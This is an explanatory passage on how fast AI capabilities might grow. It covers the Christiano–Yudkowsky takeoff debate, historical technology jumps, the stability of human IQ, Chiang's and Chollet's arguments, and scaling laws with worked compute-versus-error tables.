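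Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in the forest, where skill at science or technology was of little use, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could remain unused for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this with a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales shoot up when it finally does. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities all the time, so they should find the easy improvements early, while their systems are still weak in other ways.

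Yudkowsky answers that this explains why evolution took so long to produce general intelligence, but not why a small change then had such broad effects, including abilities evolution had not selected for, such as nuclear engineering. He agrees that developers who aim for generality may get it earlier, in a system less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But that system might also write code, do exact arithmetic and inspect its own program, none of which early humans could do, so it might not stay weak for long. Christiano's conclusion requires that an AI be general enough to double the world economy but not to build a much better AI, and that nobody find a better design during those four years. Yudkowsky sees no reason to treat this as the default.

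Christiano and Yudkowsky then tried to work out what had changed in the brain. Christiano thinks it was mainly size. He estimates that extending the relationship between brain size and intelligence among living people down to a chimpanzee-sized brain gives a drop of about four standard deviations, to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky objected that many people with such scores have brain damage, so they are a poor guide to what a smaller healthy brain could do. He also asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, are not more intelligent than we are, and why large dinosaurs never evolved bigger brains to become more intelligent, when the extra burden would have been relatively small for them. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer connections between their neurons. Christiano added that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both birds and primates, which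 suggests that the important changes began long before humans.

When Cotra asked for evidence of a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky said that his model did not require one. He was more confident that primates had better designs than dinosaurs, and he expected the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to have had 95% of what mattered. This weakens the comparison between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that a missing ingredient appeared suddenly, because much of the progress would have been spread over tens of millions of years. It does not refute Yudkowsky's main point, since the last 5% could still have made an enormous difference.

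Culture also complicates the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no rockets. Writing and science came later, without any new kind of brain, and they account for much of the difference between what chimpanzees and modern humans can do. An AI trained on human writing starts with a large part of what culture has given us. It might therefore gain very quickly from a better design, or it might already have most of the benefit that culture gave to humans. We can't tell which from the evolutionary record, so although the record is a reason to take a jump seriously, it is a poor guide to how likely one is.

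### How often technologies jump

Historical technologies provide more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress it was worth at the earlier rate, with 10 to 100 years counting as moderate and at least 100 as large. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 trends and found ten events that clearly caused large jumps and five that clearly caused moderate ones. Another 48 events seemed to be at least ten years ahead of trend, but the earlier data were too unclear to confirm this.

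The share of trends with large jumps, ten in 37, gives at most a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps (AI Impacts, 2015). The figure is also hard to generalize from because several of the trends cover centuries, and one of them, the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic, jumped twice.

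Many of the jumps were in a single measure that mattered less than it seemed to. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of the trend, but it lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, against a previous record of about one mile, but did little military damage. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages but took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

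How early the *Great Eastern* was also depends on the trend used for comparison. Grace got the figure of 400 years by assuming that ships would grow at a steady or exponential rate. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Christiano expects AI progress to accelerate in a similar way, so an advance that looks like a jump on an exponential chart may be what he predicted.

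Nuclear weapons are the best example for Yudkowsky's view. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace mentions several possible reasons for the jump: they used a newly discovered source of energy, they needed a minimum mass of material to work at all, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on them. Christiano calls them the outer limit of what he finds plausible for AI. He adds that the jump in destruction per dollar was smaller, and that a significant improvement on that measure took a few more years and tens of billions more dollars. Yudkowsky suspects that someone can always find a measure on which a jump disappears. But cost is a natural measure here, and both descriptions are true. A single bomb could suddenly destroy a city,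 while the effect on overall military power was more gradual.

The first aircraft fit Christiano's argument better. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew only a few hundred feet, at up to about 30 miles an hour, and engineers had to improve it greatly before it mattered to the economy. Yudkowsky is right, though, that the brothers had no earlier machine that flew 80% slower, since a machine either flies or doesn't. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when an aircraft first crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this did not affect the record until one could fly far enough. Anyone following both the speed and the range of aircraft could have seen the jump coming. AI might jump in the same way if it improved steadily at many tasks but could not do research alone until it had mastered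 all of them.

Yudkowsky's favorite example within AI is AlphaGo. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is the unit of handicap in Go). Christiano estimated that the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best program of four years earlier, roughly on trend. A later version was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 program, when 200 points a year was normal. After allowing for the extra computing power and for flaws in the ratings, Christiano put it about ten years ahead of schedule, which would make it only a moderate jump. He attributes the jump to the small number of people who had worked on Go before Google's DeepMind took it up. That explanation fits his theory, but it also implies that AI can jump when a rich company turns to a neglected problem.

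Judging by the historical record, any given technology is more likely to advance smoothly than to jump, particularly if it already attracts heavy investment. But jumps aren't so rare that developers can ignore them.

### What each side said would count as evidence

Neither man found it easy to name a prediction that would separate their views before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky said he knew little about the period before then. Forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them, though he often cites AlphaGo as a surprise for people who expect smooth progress.

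They did agree on some signs that would favor Christiano. Yudkowsky said he would recognize the world Christiano predicted if AI clearly caused 10% growth in the world economy in one year, or if the carmaker Tesla were preparing a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and raw materials. He also said that an observer should lean slightly towards Christiano if individual projects to build general AI began to cost more than $50 billion, and that at $10 trillion the evidence would favor Christiano perhaps twenty to one. AI investment has risen steeply since 2021, as Christiano expected. But totals for the whole industry don't show whether any single project has passed Yudkowsky's $50 billion mark, and the world economy has not begun to grow at 10% a year.

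Christiano listed signs that would favor Yudkowsky's view, including AI that seemed very intelligent but added little economic value, slow growth of the AI industry, and sharp breaks in the relationship between a model's size and its performance. He predicted that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, would at first earn perhaps less than $10 million a year, and that this income would then double annually. Yudkowsky said that he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Coding assistants have since become more useful over many versions, and AI now speeds up AI research without yet having produced a superintelligence. This pattern follows from Christiano's argument, but it is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had allowed for useful programs before the final jump.

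The clearest test was a bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his own estimate as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's announcement that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the same time limits as the students and without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

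Because Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability, anyone who had trusted both men equally should in principle now trust him twice as much as Christiano. Christiano later called this update too strong, since both had thought about the question for only a few hours. Before the result, Christiano had written that losing might raise his estimate of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where people put their effort than on the slow growth of models. He also warned that the bet would provide little evidence about smooth progress in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proofs and there was hardly any trend to extend.

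An AI had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before the gold, so a slightly worse system did come first. Christiano was wrong about when AI would become this good at mathematics. The result supports Yudkowsky's warning that forecasters are too confident in their trends, but it is much weaker evidence that ability jumps from useless to superhuman.

Finally, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the design of AI models. Christiano expected larger versions of GPT-3, with routine adjustments, to improve gradually until they reached human level. Yudkowsky expected that they would first need at least one major design change, which would make his reading of human evolution more plausible. They went through a list of possible changes, and Yudkowsky said which ones he would call major. Christiano pointed out that, by this standard, major changes were already happening more than once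 a year, usually with small effects. A new design would therefore support Yudkowsky's view only if it improved performance far more than the scaling laws for earlier models predict, and did so in an area where many well-funded groups were already competing.

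## The comparison with human IQ, which stays stable across life

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued from the history of species and technologies. A more familiar comparison is with a single person, who can study for decades without becoming many times more intelligent. As an argument about AI, it goes like this:

1. People learn throughout their lives.
2. Even so, their IQ hardly changes.
3. A general AI would be the same kind of learner.

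People's IQs stay fairly stable across life, even though they keep learning. If the same were true of a general AI, it could read and practice for years and gain a great deal of knowledge without becoming much more intelligent. But a person's stable IQ doesn't mean that their intelligence stays the same, and how closely an AI resembles a person depends on how its developers try to improve it.

### What an IQ score measures

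An IQ score compares a person with other people of the same age. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of each age group and set the average at 100. They set the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The formula is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for that age) / (standard deviation for that age).

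Suppose a test has 60 questions. The average six-year-old answers 12 correctly, with a standard deviation of 4, and the average 16-year-old answers 45, with a standard deviation of 6. A girl who gets 12 right at six and 45 right at 16 has an IQ of 100 both times, although she can now solve problems that she could not solve ten years earlier. If psychologists compared her later score with those of six-year-olds, her IQ would be about 224. A boy who gets 16 right at six and 45 right at 16 almost triples his score, but his IQ falls from 115 to 100 because other children his age improve more.

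A stable IQ therefore shows that people of the same age tend to change together, but not how much they change. If researchers scored every AI model against the other models released the same year, the average model would have an IQ of 100 every year, however fast AI improved. To measure takeoff, they need a fixed standard, such as what people can do today.

Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test*, report scores for a group of Scots born in 1936 who took the same 76-point test, mostly of verbal reasoning, at age 11 and again in old age. Their average rose from 49.3 at 11 to 64.6 at 70. Measured against the group's own scores at 11, the average 70-year-old would have an IQ of about 120. Most of this gain probably came before adulthood, and an age-normed IQ would not have shown any of it.

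### How well people keep their place

A person's position relative to others of the same age does stay fairly stable. Psychologists measure this rank-order stability by the correlation between two tests, which is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same relative position and 0 if the first result doesn't help predict the second. The longest studies come from Scotland. In June 1932, schools there tested almost every pupil born in 1921, a total of 87,498 children, and in June 1947 they gave the same test to 70,805 children born in 1936. Researchers later recruited 550 people from the first survey, at an average age of 79, and 1,091 from the second, at an average age of 70, mostly from in and around Edinburgh (Taylor, Pattie and Deary, 2018, *Cohort Profile Update*). These two groups are the Lothian Birth Cohorts.

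*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the Scottish follow-ups, scores at age 11 correlated .67 with scores 59 years later and .54 with scores 79 years later. These correlations are high for such long periods, but they still allow people's scores to change a lot relative to others'. Squaring the correlations shows that the early test accounts for 45% of the differences between people after 59 years and 29% after 79. A child with an IQ of 115 at 11 would on average have an IQ of about 110 at 70, with roughly a two-thirds chance of scoring between 99 and 121. Some of this change is test error, since people have good and bad days.

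Breit and colleagues combined 205 studies, with 87,408 participants in total, that had tested the same people more than once. For 20-year-olds who took a second test five years later, the average correlation between the two scores was .76. Stability was low among preschool children, rose quickly during childhood, and stayed high from late adolescence to late adulthood. In the studies that reported test reliability, correcting for unreliability raised the average correlation from .76 to about .86. Breit says in Bionity's *IQ does not remain the same throughout life* that results are not highly stable over a whole life. So the claim that IQ hardly changes is roughly right for adults over some years, but it is too strong for a lifetime and wrong for small children.

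### What experience and schooling add

A better version of the analogy does not depend on IQ. We can ask whether forty more years of experience make a 60-year-old better than a 20-year-old at solving problems in absolute terms.

How intelligence changes with age depends on the kind of problem. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence is a person's store of learned knowledge and skill. Breit and colleagues explain that both rise during childhood, but fluid intelligence begins to fall after young adulthood, while crystallized intelligence keeps rising into late adulthood and declines only towards the end of life. The fall in fluid intelligence may be steeper than long studies suggest. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, low scorers tend to drop out of these studies, and those who remain get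 better at the tests through practice.

People's rank among their peers is also more stable for knowledge than for reasoning. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, followed up children whom psychologists had tested individually in 1947. At 77, they read aloud a list of irregularly spelled words, which people can usually pronounce only if they already know them. Scores on this reading test correlated .72 with their scores at 11, compared with .50 for a set of mainly fluid tests. Only 131 of the original 1,208 children took part, and they had scored higher than average at 11, so these figures are less certain than those from the larger studies.

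Forty years of adult experience make people more knowledgeable but no better at solving unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that a learner can accumulate knowledge for a long time without gaining much general ability.

Schooling shows that the learner's ability is not completely fixed. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined results from 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. The difficulty is that intelligent children also tend to stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies that tried to separate cause from effect, in one of three ways:

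- Some compared people of similar earlier IQ who went on to get different amounts of education.
- Some used changes in the law that made pupils stay at school longer.
- Some compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart.

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different areas at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that researchers compared the military entrance tests of more than 100,000 young men and found that each additional year of school had raised IQ by an average of 3.7 points.

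The effect seems to shrink with age. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the estimates from the combined studies as 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. It questions whether higher education has any effect, because earlier tests measure ability imperfectly. People whose ability was underestimated are more likely than others with the same score both to go to university and to score higher later, so the apparent gain from university may be intelligence they already had.

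Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that schooling raised both fluid and crystallized intelligence among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Besides teaching the knowledge that tests ask for, schools can therefore make human learners somewhat better at unfamiliar problems, particularly early on. The gains are modest, and the studies don't show that they keep adding up over many years.

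### Three ways to improve an AI

Teachers have to work with the brain an adult already has. AI developers can make a system larger or train it again from scratch, which would be like giving a badly taught adult a blank brain and a better education. They can also run it faster and copy it, though this produces more work without making the system more intelligent. Whether the analogy with IQ holds depends on which of these they do.

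The comparison with human IQ holds well for a released model whose parameters no longer change. After a year of working with documents from its users and keeping notes, the model will have more information to consult, including methods that worked before, but it will be about as able to handle an unfamiliar problem as it was at the start. It is even more limited than an adult, whose brain changes with practice. This limitation helps explain why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Users can still get better answers by letting the model work longer on each problem, but that improvement doesn't come from experience.

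*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* points out that human intelligence is fairly stable throughout life and nobody can attach a second brain to their own, but developers can give an AI far more computing power. For example, they can train a new model of the same design at ten times the scale. We can't learn what a brain ten times as large could do by comparing a person's IQ at 20 and at 60. The measured results of larger and longer training, which the next two chapters cover, are much better evidence. Those results might show that AI stops improving for a reason unrelated to IQ, since a design that can't learn some ability at all won't learn it from ten times as much training.

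The analogy fits even less well when a model designs its successor, because that is like a person building an AI, not a person studying. AI researchers' IQs have presumably changed very little since 2020, but the models they build have improved enormously. A designer whose intelligence stays constant can therefore build better and better systems. The important question is whether those systems are also better designers, and the stability of human IQ doesn't help answer it.

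### Chiang's argument that nobody has raised anyone's intelligence

In *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction author Ted Chiang (2021) uses IQ to question whether such a series would continue. If intelligence could improve itself, a person with an IQ of 300 should be able to work out how to raise somebody from 300 to 350, who could then raise somebody to 400, and so on. Many people have an IQ of 130 and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has managed to raise another person from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. Perhaps nobody is intelligent enough yet, but even someone with an IQ of 300 might only be able to raise other people to 200, and the series would end there.

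The research on schooling partly supports Chiang. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob describe education as the most consistent, robust and durable method yet found for raising IQ, but it adds only a few points per year of schooling. Teachers can't redesign a brain, and Chiang thinks we may never understand ours well enough to do so. He gives the example of a roundworm. Scientists have mapped every connection between its 302 neurons and still can't fully explain its behavior, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

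*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* replies, however, that computing power is the main way to increase an AI's intelligence, and that developers can use it without knowing how the resulting model works. This is a strong reply, because the field already makes progress this way. The same essay suggests that raising someone's IQ from 300 to 301 sounds easier than raising it to 350, and that fifty such steps would give the same result. This argument is much weaker, because each step might add less than the one before, as in Chalmers's example of gains that keep halving.

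Chiang's best example is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions that a computer can run. A programmer who is unhappy with a slow compiler writes a better one. The old compiler has to translate it, so the new one produces fast programs but is itself still slow. The programmer then uses the new compiler to translate its own code, and gets a compiler that is fast and also produces fast programs. Repeating the step does nothing more, because the same code gives the same result. The program has improved itself once, and any further progress requires new ideas, which only the programmer has. The example shows that being able to work on itself is not enough for a program to keep improving. It does not apply to an AI that can think of better compilers, because that AI would be in the programmer's position.

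Chiang doubts that an AI with a programmer's abilities could build a better AI. Suppose it is as good as an average programmer who writes a thousand lines of code a day, and runs a hundred times as fast. In a year it could write about 36 million lines, slightly fewer than the Windows XP operating system had. But a better AI would need a research breakthrough, and an average programmer might not make one in a hundred years. Even very good scientists seldom make several alone. James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the structure of DNA in 1953 and worked for decades afterwards, but other people made the later breakthroughs, such as the methods for reading and copying DNA. Chiang concludes that research needs a large population, and that developers might have to create thousands of human-level AIs to get one as capable as a person with a doctorate in physics.

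Once developers had one AI that could do a physicist's work, they could copy it, although the copies would lack the variety of a human population. The last step of that argument assumes instead that AIs would vary as people do and that developers would have to accept whatever abilities each one had.

### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

Chiang sees human civilization as what really improves itself. Inventing calculus did not make Newton more intelligent, but everyone after him could use it to solve new problems and invent further methods. The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his claim that none of the billions of people who have ever lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet thinks civilization as a whole may do it, and that the resulting AIs will be no more able than we are to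 design a greater intelligence alone.

Counting those billions of lives as failed attempts is misleading. Almost none of these people had a computer, and few were trying to build an intelligent machine. A human-level AI trained on human writing would also hardly be working alone in Chollet's sense.

Chollet's more interesting claim is that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read or write and would have met few intellectual challenges. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Chollet concludes that our surroundings, rather than our brains, now limit what we can do, so a better brain alone would not help much.

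In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so comparing gifted people with average ones can't tell us what a very different mind could do. Even the most intelligent chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but nobody would conclude from this that people couldn't reach the Moon. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, is more direct evidence. Human players had built up their understanding of Go over many generations, through books and games against masters. AlphaGo Zero learned to play far better than any of them in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

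This refutes the idea that an AI could never surpass in a short time what a whole culture has learned, but it does not settle how often that will happen. A computer can play millions of games of Go in a few days and determine the winner of each. Programming and parts of mathematics are similar. But a new drug has to work in a living body, and greater intelligence can't make the body respond sooner. Chollet's argument is therefore much stronger for drug development than for Go or programming. AI research lies somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but the large ones take months.

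Chollet also cites a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems, and infers that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a coin that may be biased. A simple 18th-century rule puts the chance of heads on the next throw at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about two thirds. The rule would be useless in a world where the past was no guide to the future, but in ours it works for a coin with any bias. A person is more general still, and can also spot a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails. Some learners are therefore more general than others in any world as orderly as ours, and the theorem sets no limit at human level.

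The two also disagree about what holds AI research back. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast. He guessed that progress might become only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments, but that would be a huge change. Even if his guess is wrong, it is hard to believe that the speed-up would be close to zero, as Chollet's claim implies.

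### Knowledge and reasoning in language models

The difference between knowledge and reasoning has led to a dispute about language models. In people the two usually go together, because good reasoners pick up knowledge faster and nobody has time to learn everything. But a model trains on far more text than a person could read, so it may have much more knowledge than a person who reasons equally well. A top score on a university entrance exam would then be weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a student.

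In 2026 *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* asked what would follow if models' reasoning were improving only slowly and most of their progress came from training data on the relevant subjects. The essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that general-purpose data may run out between 2026 and 2032. Companies would then have to collect or create data for one field after another, and AI would improve quickly in the fields they chose and slowly in the rest.

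The essay treats this as a possibility and gives evidence on the other side. Without special training, models play well at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They also do well on Chollet's ARC-AGI test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet called the first version the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence (quoted in Willison, 2025). Failing it shows an almost total inability to adapt to unfamiliar problems, while passing it shows at least some fluid intelligence. But models may have trained on similar puzzles, and they often need very long chains of reasoning for ones that most people solve at a glance.

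Tasks that separate memory from reasoning more cleanly would help. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the past?*, use chess, which is a good choice because the usual opening positions occur in huge numbers of recorded games, while a position from late in an odd game may never have occurred before. A model that relied on recall should play much worse in these unfamiliar positions.

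AI now makes new discoveries, which are harder to explain as recall. The proof about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026 was not in any training data. A model trained on the literature of every field may make some discoveries by combining published results that no single mathematician knew, without inventing a new concept. But human researchers make many of their discoveries the same way, and this explanation becomes less convincing as AI solves more hard problems.

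Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence* defines an AI's crystallized intelligence as how well it does with very little thinking, such as a single pass through the model, and its fluid intelligence as how much better it does when it thinks as much as it can. By this definition, a model that solves hard problems after hours of reasoning has a lot of fluid intelligence, even if a person would have needed much less effort. Fluid intelligence can also become crystallized. A model might work out a solution slowly, and developers could then train the next model on it so that it knows the answer at once. People do this too when they practice, but each person has to do it separately.

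If the intelligence of today's models is mostly crystallized, the conclusion of the IQ analogy would be true of them for now, because of how they learn. They would gain knowledge and skill in the fields they are trained on without getting much better at unfamiliar problems. But AI research is one of those fields, and AI companies produce plenty of data about it. Models with modest fluid intelligence could therefore help researchers find a design that learns from much less data, and systems built on that design might not have the same weakness.

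## What larger scale buys a learning system

When developers train a model at ten times the scale without changing its design, they can predict quite accurately how far its error will fall, but they are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do. This is why people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one can both cite the same results.

### How error depends on size and data

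During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, L, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have an error of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have an error of 2.30.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how this error falls as models grow. The usual form is

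L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the other values from many training runs. The term A/N^a is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error due to limited data. E is the floor, the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

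Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a model's error falls smoothly as its size, data and compute increase. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that developers who double a model's size should also double its data. They then used these proportions to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of data per parameter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the models his team studied and partly to leaving some parameters out of the count.

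Hoffmann's own formula also contained an error. His group had used three methods to find the best ratio of training data to model size. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, the fitted formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colors of points on a published chart. When they refitted the formula, it also gave about 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published constants had made the fit worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the advice to increase model size and data together.

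### Ten times the compute

With the refitted constants, the formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so its error is 0.1567 above the floor. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The size term then falls to 0.0546 and the data term to 0.0493, which reduces the error above the floor by about a third, to 0.1039. The table continues the calculation.

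| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each row has ten times as much compute as the one before and about a third less error above the floor, so the returns diminish. Halving that error takes about 50 times the compute. The developer also needs more data as well as a larger model. With the data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would stay 0.0752 above the floor.

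The lower rows are less certain because they lie far beyond the models that Hoffmann's group trained to fit the formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in how researchers train their models and fit the curve can lead to significantly different conclusions. The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different equation, which reduced prediction error far outside the fitted range by 84% in one comparison with Hoffmann's, but by only 6% in another.

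### Smooth error and steep gains on tasks

A fall in total error from 1.974 to 1.921 raises the typical probability the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) from 13.9% to 14.6%, and at the floor it would be only 16.2%. These gains look small, but they are averaged over every token in the text, and most tokens are poor tests of ability. Many are easy to predict, like the second half of a common phrase, and others are close to random, like a stranger's phone number. Only a few depend on hard reasoning, such as the number at the end of a long calculation. A model that learned to do such calculations might lower its average error very slightly but become far more useful.

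The error floor is also not a limit on intelligence. To reach it, a model would have to predict everything predictable in human writing, including the results of calculations that no person could do mentally. We can't work out from the formula how much of that ability a given reduction in error will bring.

A smooth fall in error rate can produce a steep rise in performance when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5% of steps, and this rate falls by a third with every tenfold increase in compute.

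| Compute | Mistakes per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100× | 2.2% | 80% | 11% |
| 10,000× | 1% | 91% | 37% |
| 1,000,000× | 0.4% | 96% | 64% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute raises the success rate on the short task by a third and on the long task about eighteenfold. Nobody has shown that mistakes on real tasks fall at the same rate as prediction error, and models can correct the mistakes they detect, so the example shows only that the two patterns are compatible.

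Scores on real tests similarly rise with the amount of computation used in training. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models trained with less than 10^24 calculations did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. Above 10^24, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in calculations. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the rise was about 17 points, though the trend was noisier. Scores can also rise quickly from one year to the next. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark (a standard test for AI) that its makers meant to be very difficult for models, rose by 30 percentage points within a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

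People who expect a slow takeoff can point out that each further reduction in error takes ten times as much compute as the last. People who expect a fast one can reply that a modest reduction may take a model from useless to reliable at an important task, as Yudkowsky argued about self-driving cars. Both are right, and the scaling law can't be used to tell which takeoff to expect because it relates error to compute, not time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the error above the floor falls by about a quarter a year, and if compute stops growing, progress from scaling stops too.

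Steep gains in particular abilities matter more for safety than the smooth fall in error. Before a training run, a developer may be able to predict the model's final error to within a few percent but not whether it will be able to carry out a long cyberattack. Tests on smaller models give some warning, but a success rate of 0.6% is easy to overlook or dismiss.

### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years. Weak models all score near the bottom, strong ones all score near the top, and the test can distinguish only those in between. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks, much as examiners compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

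expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − H))),

where C is the model's capability, H is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how steeply scores on it rise. A computer estimates all three from the scores of many models on many tests. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

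The index shows that how steeply scores rise depends partly on the test. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML. The same improvement would therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on ARC-AGI but steady progress on WeirdML.

A fixed gain on the index requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor. For example, Epoch AI scores Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters at 115 and the one with 405 billion at 129. Meta trained both on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took roughly 50 times the compute for a gain of 14 points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the index, compares models within three Llama families. Its results, converted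 to index points, show that a 10-point gain takes about 12 times the compute on average, with the families ranging from 8 to 33 times.

This does not mean that each gain matters less, because steady progress on the index can accompany exponential growth in something people care about, such as the length of task a model can complete. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length, called the time horizon.

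The best models gained about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best models have gained about 14 points a year. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored about 4 points above the earlier trend, equal to about eight months of progress at the old rate. That is a very small jump by the standards of AI Impacts, which counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. The lasting shift to faster progress was much more important, and it came from a change in method that the scaling laws for earlier models did not predict.

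The index has limits too. A single number can't show that one model is better at programming and another at interpreting images, and developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Good scores don't guarantee good work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on the index.

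### How much comes from better algorithms

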